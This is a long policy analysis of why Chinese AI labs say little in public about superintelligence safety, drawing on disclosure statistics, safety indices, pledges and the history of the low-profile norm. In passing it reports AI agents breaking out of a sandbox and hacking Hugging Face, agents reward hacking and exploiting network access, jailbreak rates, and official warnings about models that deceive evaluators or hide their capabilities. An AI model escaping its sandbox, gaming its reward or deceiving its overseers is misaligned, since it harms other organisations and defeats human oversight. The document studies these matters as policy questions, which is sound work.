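# Low-Profile Communication in Chinese Technology Firms and Their Silence on Superintelligence Safety

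## The silence and the cultural explanation for it

Chinese technology companies have a reputation for keeping a low profile. Their founders seldom give interviews, and the companies avoid grand claims and expect the market to judge them by their products. This reputation is one possible explanation for why the leading Chinese developers of artificial intelligence (AI) hardly mention the dangers of superintelligence, which American laboratories, above all Anthropic and OpenAI, discuss often. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work.

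On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading labs to slow down, and Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attributed the appeal to commercial motives in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Kyle Chan pointed out in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that the founders of Chinese AI companies do not issue such warnings. None of them describes superhuman AI, as Altman did in 2015, as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Chan wrote that this kind of talk is not part of Chinese tech culture. His remark is an impression from an opinion article, not the result of a search through company statements, and a single speech could overturn it.

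Chinese AI companies have been quieter about superintelligence safety than Chinese officials. Chan himself notes that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July 2026, and that a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, later spoke of "extreme loss of control". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, carried a warning that AI could come to threaten human survival. An explanation of the silence therefore has to account for why the labs stay quiet while officials have begun to raise the matter.

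### The Chinese developers

China's AI developers are either large technology companies or start-ups. Among the large companies, Alibaba makes the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging platform WeChat and builds its own models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao, which has about 380 million monthly users according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

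DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in Hangzhou, is the best known of the start-ups. In January 2025 it released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and it claimed to have trained the model for about $6 million. Nvidia, the American chip maker, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models, and Moonshot makes the Kimi models. MiniMax is a smaller start-up in Shanghai. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on the output of its Claude model.

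80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones. If that is right, within a year the Chinese labs will face whatever dangers the American labs see in their current systems.

Most of these companies release their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. After release, the developer has little control over what people do with the parameters, and the filters on its own website do not apply to downloaded copies.

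### What the labs do talk about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Chinese labs are open about wanting to build it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says that DeepSeek calls itself "a research team dedicated to exploring AGI" and that Moonshot also gives AGI as its goal.

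They also discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. According to South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (2026), the British mathematician Jack Good coined "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for a runaway cycle that would leave human intelligence far behind. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

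The next step in the American argument is missing. Amodei and others fear that the cycle could end in loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. jacquesthibs's impression is that the Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take the prospect of AGI seriously, but artificial superintelligence (ASI) much less so. This may be partly because they expect AI to progress differently. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to need interaction with the physical world, for example through robots, and so to arrive more slowly than it would in a purely software-driven explosion.

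### One word for safety and security

Chinese companies' statements on this subject are hard to interpret in translation because the word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. A company that promises AI *anquan* may mean that its model will not escape its operators' control, that hackers cannot break in, or that its chatbot will not say anything about Taiwan that the Party dislikes.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and a ByteDance subsidiary, signed commitments on AI *anquan*, which the official English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took the text as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project disagreed, citing standards for generative AI that the Cyberspace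 Administration released in March 2025 with input from ten of the signatories. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One of the drafting bodies helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Colville concludes that the signatories probably understood *anquan* in the regulator's sense, which puts political security first. The overlap in membership shows that the companies knew this sense, but not that it was the only one they had in mind. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a signatory never had to choose between them.

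A translator has to choose between "safety" and "security." "Safety" can wrongly suggest that a company has joined the debate about runaway AI, while "security" can obscure a real remark about loss of control. The danger the speaker names is a better guide to the meaning than the noun. The Chinese term for AGI needs similar care, because it can also mean general-purpose AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that "general-purpose AI" was a safe reading of Beijing's use of the term in 2017 but no longer is, because the current Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models.

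### What counts as a statement

A superintelligence safety statement is a public account of the dangers of AI far beyond human ability and of what a lab will do about them, made by the lab or by a founder or executive speaking for it. Amodei's essay is an example. He argued from early signs of recursive self-improvement and from incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their assigned tasks, and Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, as The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* describes.

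Employees' personal statements do not count as company statements in either country. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", in a post quoted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). His post is blunter than most official documents, but it is personal. On 13 September, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a blog post about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities, and the company neither endorsed it nor asked him to take it down, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu worried that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves. Liang has voiced related concerns about monopolies over computing power and the distorting influence of capital, according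 to a Guardian column by Lavender Au that the Bulgarian article *Глас от Пекин* summarises. Liu's and Liang's warnings about AI are serious, but they do not concern losing control of it.

Three routine activities also fall outside the definition, though Chinese companies may describe all of them with the word *anquan*:

- Content moderation, which keeps a chatbot from producing deepfakes of political leaders or forbidden opinions.
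- Regulatory filing. A company has to file a public-facing model with the Cyberspace Administration, and the model has to pass the regulator's tests, before release.
- Ordinary model testing, which measures what a present-day system will do, such as help with a cyberattack. Few Chinese developers publish even these results: a SemiAnalysis count cited in Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* found them for 3.6% of 857 models.

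A risk policy from DeepSeek comes close to counting as a statement on superintelligence safety. DeepSeek published a summary of the policy on 3 December 2026, which the Yicai reporter Liu (2026) describes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek named loss of control as one of four major risks, alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and harmful manipulation. It defined loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. It also set conditions for releasing the weights of its strongest systems. This report does not count the policy because DeepSeek grades each new model against the best existing models, and Yicai's account does not mention superintelligence. A reader with a looser definition could fairly count it, so it is safer to say that Chinese labs make few such statements than that they make none.

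### The explanation in four premises

The cultural explanation is easy to accept but harder to test until it is split into the four claims it depends on.

1. Chinese technology has a low-profile norm, an expectation in the business community that firms and founders avoid public attention and grand claims and let products speak.
2. The frontier labs, the developers of China's most capable models, follow this norm.
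3. Those labs make few or no superintelligence safety statements.
4. The norm is the cause. Without it, the labs would speak.

The low-profile norm might be real among older manufacturers but weak among AI start-ups. A founder who announces that he is building AGI has already made about as grand a claim as a technology company can make. A norm against grand claims should have discouraged that announcement too, so defenders of the cultural explanation have to explain why the norm would discourage talk of danger but not talk of ambition.

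The cultural explanation depends most on the premise that the low-profile norm causes the silence, which is also the hardest premise to establish. A norm about speaking can only suppress something that people would otherwise say. If the heads of Chinese labs think superintelligence is decades off, they would have no statements to make even without the norm. The low profile and the silence may also share a cause. Founders who fear the state have reason to avoid both attention and large political questions, and to outsiders this would look just like modesty.

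Two writers come close to the cultural explanation, but each emphasizes a different cause. The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) gives the best short description of the norm in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, published on the legal and security site Lawfare. The leaders of Chinese AI companies "quietly focus on building AI tools" and do not present themselves as larger than their work. Liang rarely gives interviews. When interviewers ask the head of the robot maker Unitree why he builds humanoids, he always answers that it makes money. Wang traces this modesty to fear, since Chinese entrepreneurs have seen what happens to people who appear too independent and have learned that the state decides what AI is for. Chan mentions tech culture but then gives a technical reason, which is that Chinese companies, with limited computing power and slower progress, believe self-improvement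 is still far from taking off.

In September 2025, Digitimes gave a more commercial explanation, that Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because regulators and investors are slow to accept a model that looks risky. Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, told Thompson that people who build AI in the West grew up on science fiction about life after AGI, and that this shapes how they talk. If he is right, it is the Americans' behaviour that needs a cultural explanation, because Chinese founders are talking the way most companies do.

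The idea that a norm of modesty keeps Chinese firms quiet is often confused with the idea that Chinese people worry less about AI. These are different causes, since an engineer can be frightened of AI and still be discreet about it. The second idea has some support in a KPMG survey that Wang cites, in which 69% of respondents in China said that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. Wang warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value because the country censors criticism of state goals.

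### What an outsider can infer from silence

The answer matters because many people treat public statements as a measure of safety work. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that American labs can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese labs. Washington therefore has a practical reason to ask whether Chinese labs are working on the control of advanced AI, and their silence is often the first evidence available.

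The strength of that evidence depends on how often a careful lab would stay silent. Suppose an observer starts at even odds that a given lab does serious work on superintelligence safety, and that a lab without such work always stays silent. If a strong norm would keep a careful lab silent nine times out of ten, silence raises the probability that the work is missing from 50% to only about 53%. If a careful lab would stay silent just two times out of ten, silence raises it to about 83%. The figures are invented, but they show why the dispute is about how strong the norm is, since silence gives the observer good reason to worry only if the norm is weak or absent.

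Silence about safety is not evidence that a lab is careful, however strong the norm of low-profile communication. A careful lab might say little because it prefers to be judged by its engineering, but a lab with no safety work would be just as quiet.

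## What Chinese developers have published and what they have left unsaid

Chinese labs are much quieter about superintelligence than about AI safety in general. Several have signed safety pledges, tested their models and published papers on how AI agents misbehave. Others may have done as much without telling anyone. It helps to sort what each company has disclosed into five levels:

1. No safety work known: outsiders have no evidence that the company tests its models for danger.
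2. Work done but unpublished: the company runs tests, but the results stay inside it or go only to officials.
3. General principles or pledges: the company announces what it intends to do, without reporting what it found.
4. Published safety results: the company releases the outcome of a safety test with or after a model.
5. Statements about superintelligence or loss of control: the company discusses the dangers of either in public.

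The levels rank companies by how much they tell the public, and a company that discloses a lot can still have unsafe models. The top level is also broader than the earlier definition of a superintelligence safety statement, because a company can worry about losing control of a system that is far from superintelligent.

### Published test results

The most systematic evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. In October 2026 it reported on 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express gives the main figures in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 models, but only nine of these (1.1% of the total) had results available at or before launch.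 It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. That leaves 13 with some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

SemiAnalysis used a strict definition of disclosure. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models and recorded each one's release date, licence and whether its weights could be downloaded. They then searched the release notes, technical reports and model cards (fact sheets that developers publish with a model). A document counted only if it gave a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A company got no credit for merely writing that it had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe, and a result for its main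 model did not count towards that model's other sizes and versions.

That last rule probably makes the developers look more secretive than they are. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published safety results only for the largest would score 10%, while a start-up that published results for its only model would score 100%. The count also goes back to 2021, when models could do far less and developers had less reason to test them for dangerous abilities. SemiAnalysis advises against ranking the companies by their percentages because they name their versions and sizes differently. A higher rate at a start-up than at Alibaba or Tencent would therefore be weak evidence that the start-up is more open.

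It also found that, however versions are counted, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Of the 31 results, 22 came out only after the model had been released.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards, which are longer documents on a model's tests and risks, with some of their major models. The two countries' labs therefore differ in what they publish about their best systems. But American companies also release many minor models, so their percentage under the same rules might be low too.

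### Tests that outsiders never see

SemiAnalysis stresses that a missing result does not show that a company skipped the test. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk in *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies have to submit a battery of tests to regulators, and that most of the work concerns political and social content. Any company with a public chatbot in China has therefore done some testing, so the lowest of the five levels is almost empty. But a company can pass these tests without learning whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

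DeepSeek claims to go further. Arab48 reports that the company has published a document about how its models work and how it trains them. In it, DeepSeek says that it evaluates the models for safety, stages attacks on them and is developing internal systems for managing risk. It also says that it uses specialised data to bring the models closer to human values. It admits that its models can produce false information and that it cannot fully prevent this. The document does not include safety test results for any particular model. SemiAnalysis excluded general safety claims like DeepSeek's from its count.

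Chinese companies may be even less likely to publish what goes wrong inside the lab. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed-off test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and OpenAI disclosed the incident. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* whether a Chinese lab would disclose a similar incident. He points out that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. American federal law does not guarantee public disclosure either, so OpenAI and Anthropic published more than they had to.

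Colville searched the Chinese labs' technical papers for incidents the labs had admitted to. He found agents that exploited network access their sandboxes already allowed, and some that crashed internal infrastructure. None of the papers described an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or caused an incident in another organisation's systems. Perhaps neither has happened at a Chinese lab, but Colville notes that many of the labs withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies, so an outsider would have trouble finding out.

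At least one lab tried to publish more and then stopped. Z.ai published a ledger of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and claimed that it listed only those already public. It later removed the ledger from its website and said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that the labs' disclosures are subject to government control. The cultural explanation fits this episode poorly, since Z.ai was willing to advertise what its model had found. However, Beijing has specific rules on how companies disclose vulnerabilities, so Z.ai's retreat does not show that it would have to stay quiet about superintelligence.

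Ignorance of the American debate is not a good explanation for the silence either. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, visited China and heard of a large technology company there that has an AI agent read and report on American discussions of AI safety every day. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* also cites a database kept by Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, which shows that Chinese output of AI safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by the middle of 2026. Labenz puts the monthly figure for the United States and other English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred, and the Chinese papers he saw closely resembled Western work. The Chinese figures cover the whole country, so they do not show how much of the research comes from the companies that build the most capable models.

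### The commitments of December 2024

The main example of a pledge is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The document came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry. An industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the document with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies had signed at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier.

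The signatories of both documents promise to do red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find severe threats before others do. They also promise to be open about what their frontier models can and cannot do, and to build teams or other structures responsible for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. The Chinese signatories promise more on protecting data and critical infrastructure. They also promise suitable safeguards for open-source projects, which matters for companies that release their model weights.

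The largest omission is red lines, the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous. Companies that signed in Seoul agreed to name these capabilities in advance and to plan what they would do if a model reached them. The Chinese commitments do not focus on this. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to be seen embracing AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive.

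The omission of red lines matters especially for superintelligence, because to set one, a company has to describe a system it has not built yet and explain why it would be dangerous. If it sets none, it can keep every promise in the document by testing its current models, without ever mentioning AI beyond human ability.

Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others beforehand. Seven months later many more companies signed a similar text backed by a Chinese ministry, and that backing may explain the increase. According to Singer, the industry alliance's working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies may therefore have signed partly to prepare for regulation, which would make their signatures weaker evidence of what their leaders believe.

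DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all signed safety commitments, but none had published a frontier safety framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). One of the institute's reviewers described the pledges of companies without frameworks as "generic and used only as a reference". Zhipu's failure is the clearest, because it had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier and so had specifically agreed to develop such a framework. DeepSeek did not publish a risk policy until December 2026, two years after it signed the Chinese commitments. The American developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published frameworks, but all four have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause development unilaterally.

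### What DeepSeek and Alibaba report about their models

DeepSeek's technical papers include at least one unflattering result, a jailbreaking rate for its model that is up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, from the China Media Project, cites the figure and DeepSeek's assurance that a "risk control system" solves the problem. Testers at the project tried DeepSeek's own website, where the system was presumably running, and still obtained dangerous instructions within minutes. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which is now an old model.

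DeepSeek can be just as frank about its training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* draws on the company's web page about its models and the supplement to its *Nature* paper. In these disclosures, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have indirectly gained knowledge from them. It denied deliberately including such data in the final phase of its initial training.

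These disclosures weaken the cultural explanation. A company that prefers to be judged by its engineering could publish a table of jailbreak rates with every model without making any grand claims. The low-profile norm might explain why Liang does not give speeches about the end of humanity, but it explains much less well why most Chinese models come without such test results, so some of the silence must have another cause.

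Alibaba comes closest to the American discussion of control in a paper about reward hacking. An AI agent hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game and used points to measure how well it raced. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race. OpenAI named reward hacking as a main cause of the Hugging Face break-in.

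In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably. In a passage quoted by Colville, the team called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". This is a strong conclusion for a company to publish about its own methods. If developers cannot remove the flaw, they have reason to worry about agents that are much more capable than their supervisors. American labs draw that inference in public. The Qwen paper presents a technical result about current coding agents, not a company position on superintelligence.

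Outsiders can also supply some of the results that developers leave out, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 safety benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for reward hacking, as were open models from the American company Nvidia. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's best model. Such tests can partly replace a developer's own results, but they come after release and cannot show what the company knew beforehand or what it plans to do about its next model.

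### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety about twice a year. For the edition of July 2026 its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, in six domains:

- Risk assessment: whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders test too.
- Current harms: how its models do on safety benchmarks, along with its record on incidents, privacy and military use.
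- Safety frameworks: how well its published policy identifies risks and ties them to action.
- Existential safety: its strategy and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people.
- Governance and accountability: its legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing: what it publishes about its models, which voluntary commitments it has joined, and whether its leaders acknowledge extreme risks.

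Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged their grades. It had given them a brief explanation of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by American habits of disclosure. The experts included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The table shows the three Chinese companies with Anthropic, which came first, and Musk's xAI. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

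| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | F (0.65) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D- | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | D | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D | B+ |

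All three Chinese companies had scored higher in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, when Z.ai received 1.12, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud 0.98. The institute has since added two indicators and a new panel member, which may account for part of their fall, but Anthropic's score hardly changed.

The experts called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products. Alibaba was more open than the others about its models' tendency to misbehave, and it has a safety team for Qwen and a company-wide security team. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, reviewers noted in the previous edition that China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting gave its companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies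 on some indicators. The reviewers were less generous by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected regulation rather than their own leadership, and that leaving existential safety to the government amounted to "complete passivity".

The grades are a poor measure of undisclosed safety work because the institute relies mainly on public documents. It concedes that it has difficulty telling a company that discloses little from one that does little. To reduce this problem, the institute emailed each company a 35-question survey on topics such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the use of models inside the company. Z.ai responded, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

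Completing a questionnaire is hardly self-promotion, so the low-profile norm does not obviously explain why two of the three ignored it. They may have seen little benefit in answering a foreign advocacy group that was likely to give them low scores anyway. Mistral, a French company, and xAI did not reply either.

Musk talks about the dangers of AI as loudly as anyone in the industry, yet xAI got an F for existential safety, as did Meta and Mistral. A company's leader can evidently talk about extreme risk without the company preparing for it. The institute warns that the reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match how the companies behave.

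### Loss of control and superintelligence

The table below places each main lab at the highest of the five levels that a specific document or requirement supports. These are minimum placings. Some of the 31 results SemiAnalysis found may belong to companies near the bottom and would move those companies up.

| Lab | Highest level supported | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Statement about loss of control | Risk policy of December 2026 |
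| Alibaba | Published safety results | Disclosures about misbehaviour in its models |
| Z.ai | Pledges | Seoul commitments and the Chinese commitments of December 2024 |
| ByteDance | Pledges | A subsidiary signed the December 2024 commitments |
| Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax | Work done but unpublished | Tests that companies must submit to regulators |

DeepSeek's place at the top is surprising because it has the lowest overall grade of the three Chinese companies in the index. The experts gave it an F for safety frameworks because it had none. That F is now out of date, since the institute stopped collecting evidence six months before DeepSeek published its policy. The policy does not make the risk assessment grade out of date, because a policy on how to test models cannot replace test results.

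Z.ai might have been the first Chinese lab with a real superintelligence safety statement. In late 2025 it indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The reviewers still gave it an F in that domain in July 2026, and wrote that Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral showed little evidence of engagement with the subject or little credible strategy.

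Chinese officials have meanwhile become quite specific about the risks. In September 2026 a national standards committee, working under the internet regulator, published a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Arab48, the framework warns that models might acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive the people evaluating them, and hide their capabilities. It does not impose binding duties on developers based on their models' capabilities. But it gives Chinese companies official language for discussing loss of control, and DeepSeek used the term "loss of control" in its policy less than three months later.

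No Chinese lab in the table has published a plan for keeping control of AI far beyond human ability. The institute's experts found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind either, but graded them higher for their research and their support of outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI discuss the danger in public, though without a convincing plan for it, while the Chinese labs mostly discuss the safety of their existing models.

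## What the low-profile norm is and where it comes from

The Chinese word for keeping a low profile is *didiao* (低调), literally "low tone". People use it for a founder who turns down interviews, or for a company that releases a product without making grand claims about it. Such behaviour is a norm only if others in the business expect it and those who break with it face consequences, such as ridicule, lost business or trouble with officials. Showing that Chinese technology has a low-profile norm therefore requires evidence of these consequences, not just examples of reserved founders.

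### Telling a low profile from other kinds of quiet

Modesty means understating one's own achievements. Yao (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, observes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek describes his goals as enormous and himself as ordinary. This is modest, but it follows only half of the low-profile norm, which discourages grand claims as well as personal attention.

Secrecy means withholding information, so a company that publishes its training methods but never talks about its aims has a low profile without being secretive. Chinese AI labs that release their model weights resemble such a company, though they do want people to notice them. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, an account of a visit to about ten companies in 2026, a Moonshot researcher says that without open source "no-one knows who we are".

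Self-censorship means avoiding a subject for fear of punishment. A person can censor himself without keeping a low profile. For example, a founder could appear on television every week and never mention Taiwan.

People may say little about a subject because it doesn't interest them rather than because they are holding back. Technicians at Moonshot told the same visitors that AI safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence when their company had so little computing power. One of them worried more about jobs than about extinction.

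These kinds of quiet look alike from outside, but different things would end them:

| Reason for the quiet | What the company holds back | What would make it speak |
|---|---|---|
| Low-profile norm | Publicity and grand claims | Peers and the public stop penalising founders who stand out |
| Modesty | Credit for its achievements | Someone else brings the achievements up |
| Secrecy | Facts about its work | A legal duty, or nothing left for rivals to copy |
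| Self-censorship | One dangerous subject | A believable sign that the subject is now safe |
| Lack of interest | Nothing | A reason to care |

The norm limits how much attention a company seeks more than which topics it discusses, so a dry technical paper would not break it, even one on controlling a superhuman system.

### Proverbs and engineering pride

Arguments that the norm has a cultural origin usually start with sayings, such as "the gun shoots the bird that sticks its head out" and "people fear fame as pigs fear getting fat." A more cheerful one, "keep silent, make money" (闷声大发财), became famous after President Jiang Zemin used it in front of Hong Kong journalists, according to China Brief's *Next Focal Point of China’s Stock Market*.

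Engineers may also keep a low profile because they take pride in work that other engineers can judge for themselves. After the 2026 lab visits, someone the visitors had met told The Beijing News that Chinese teams had more practical experience than their guests, the top American companies aside. But the same person also wanted publicity, and hoped the visit would bring Chinese models to the attention of companies like Apple and Walmart.

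The three sayings warn about consequences rather than praise modesty as a virtue. The bird gets shot, the pig gets slaughtered, and the quiet man gets rich. This advice is only good if somebody punishes people who stand out. That makes it hard to separate culture from politics here, because the proverb about the bird may reflect what generations of merchants learned from dealing with officials.

### Jack Ma and the halted listing

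The best-known recent punishment was that of Jack Ma, who founded the e-commerce company Alibaba and the online finance company Ant Group. In October 2020 Ant was less than two weeks from selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. It expected to raise about $37 billion, more than any company had raised in a first share sale. In a speech at a financial summit in Shanghai on 24 October, Ma called regulators too conservative and urged them to be more innovative, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Ma goes quiet after Ant IPO halt*.

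Two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, saying that Ant might not meet the requirements for listing or disclosure (Fortune, 2020). Ant then suspended the Hong Kong half of the listing itself. Many observers blamed Ma's speech. A later Fortune (2020) article cites Reuters reports that people close to Ma had tried to get him to soften the speech and that senior financial officials were furious.

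Ma had been one of the most talkative businessmen in China, but he now cancelled a television appearance and stayed out of public view for so long that journalists asked whether the police were holding him. Jeffrey Halley, a market analyst quoted by Fortune (2021), saw no evidence of that and thought Ma was choosing "to keep an extremely low profile" while his staff dealt with the regulators. When Ma spoke at Ant's 20th anniversary in December 2024, four years after the halt, *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown* (Chen, 2024) still described the speech as rare.

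Other founders withdrew in 2021. Zhang Yiming of ByteDance announced in May that he would step down as chief executive and spend more time on educational charity. The same month, Wang Xing, the chairman of the food-delivery company Meituan, posted a 1,100-year-old poem that some readers took as criticism of the government. He said he meant the short-sightedness of his own industry. Officials in Beijing then advised him to keep a low profile, according to unnamed sources cited in FA Magazine's *World's billionaire factory shudders as China cracks down*.

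Wang Xing's case is better evidence for the norm than Ma's, because officials reportedly told Wang Xing to be less visible in general. Ma explicitly criticised regulators on the eve of a deal that needed their approval, so other founders could have taken his case as a lesson in self-censorship and concluded that fame was safe as long as they didn't criticise regulators. Zhang's case is the weakest of the three, since founders everywhere retire and he gave an ordinary reason for doing so.

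Pressure also came from the public. Global Voices' *Beijing's misgivings with tech billionaire Jack Ma* (2020) describes how, after the listing collapsed, users of the social network Weibo shared a video of Ma's speeches from 2015 to 2018. In one he said that his home province of Zhejiang would prosper under Hong Kong's political system. Commenters accused him of wanting to keep his taxes from the state. The speeches had been public for years and had caused Ma no obvious trouble at the time.

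The low-profile norm is hard to explain by culture alone, because Ma was outspoken for years. If Chinese values forbade self-promotion, he should have had trouble well before 2020. He went quiet within weeks, much faster than a culture changes.

### Competition

Commercial competition could also explain the norm, even without cultural tradition or state pressure. Chinese technology markets are fiercely competitive, and a company that explains its plans gives its rivals time to copy them. A firm in this position would keep quiet until its product was on sale, then rely on the product itself to attract customers.

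Fear of being copied is a plausible reason for a phone maker or a delivery company to keep a low profile. It fits open-weight AI developers less well, because a company that mainly feared imitation would not let anyone download its best model. These developers still have secrets, such as the exact contents of their training data, so fear of copying could explain a general habit of reticence. But it doesn't explain why a lab avoids talking about the dangers of superintelligence, since a speech on that subject gives a competitor almost nothing to copy.

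### Whether "Chinese culture" can be tested

A serious objection to any explanation that appeals to Chinese culture is that people can invoke it for opposite behaviours, so it rules nothing out. An observer can cite Confucian humility when a founder avoids the press, and national pride or the importance of face when a company boasts. The visitors to the AI labs met both kinds of people on one trip. Researchers gave practical reasons for releasing their models, while policy and communications staff spoke of open source as a lofty ideal.

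The defender of the norm can reply by being more specific. A norm with a known cause and a known penalty makes predictions that can turn out false:

- If inherited values are the cause, people should be about equally reserved wherever those values are shared, and a change in government policy should make little difference.
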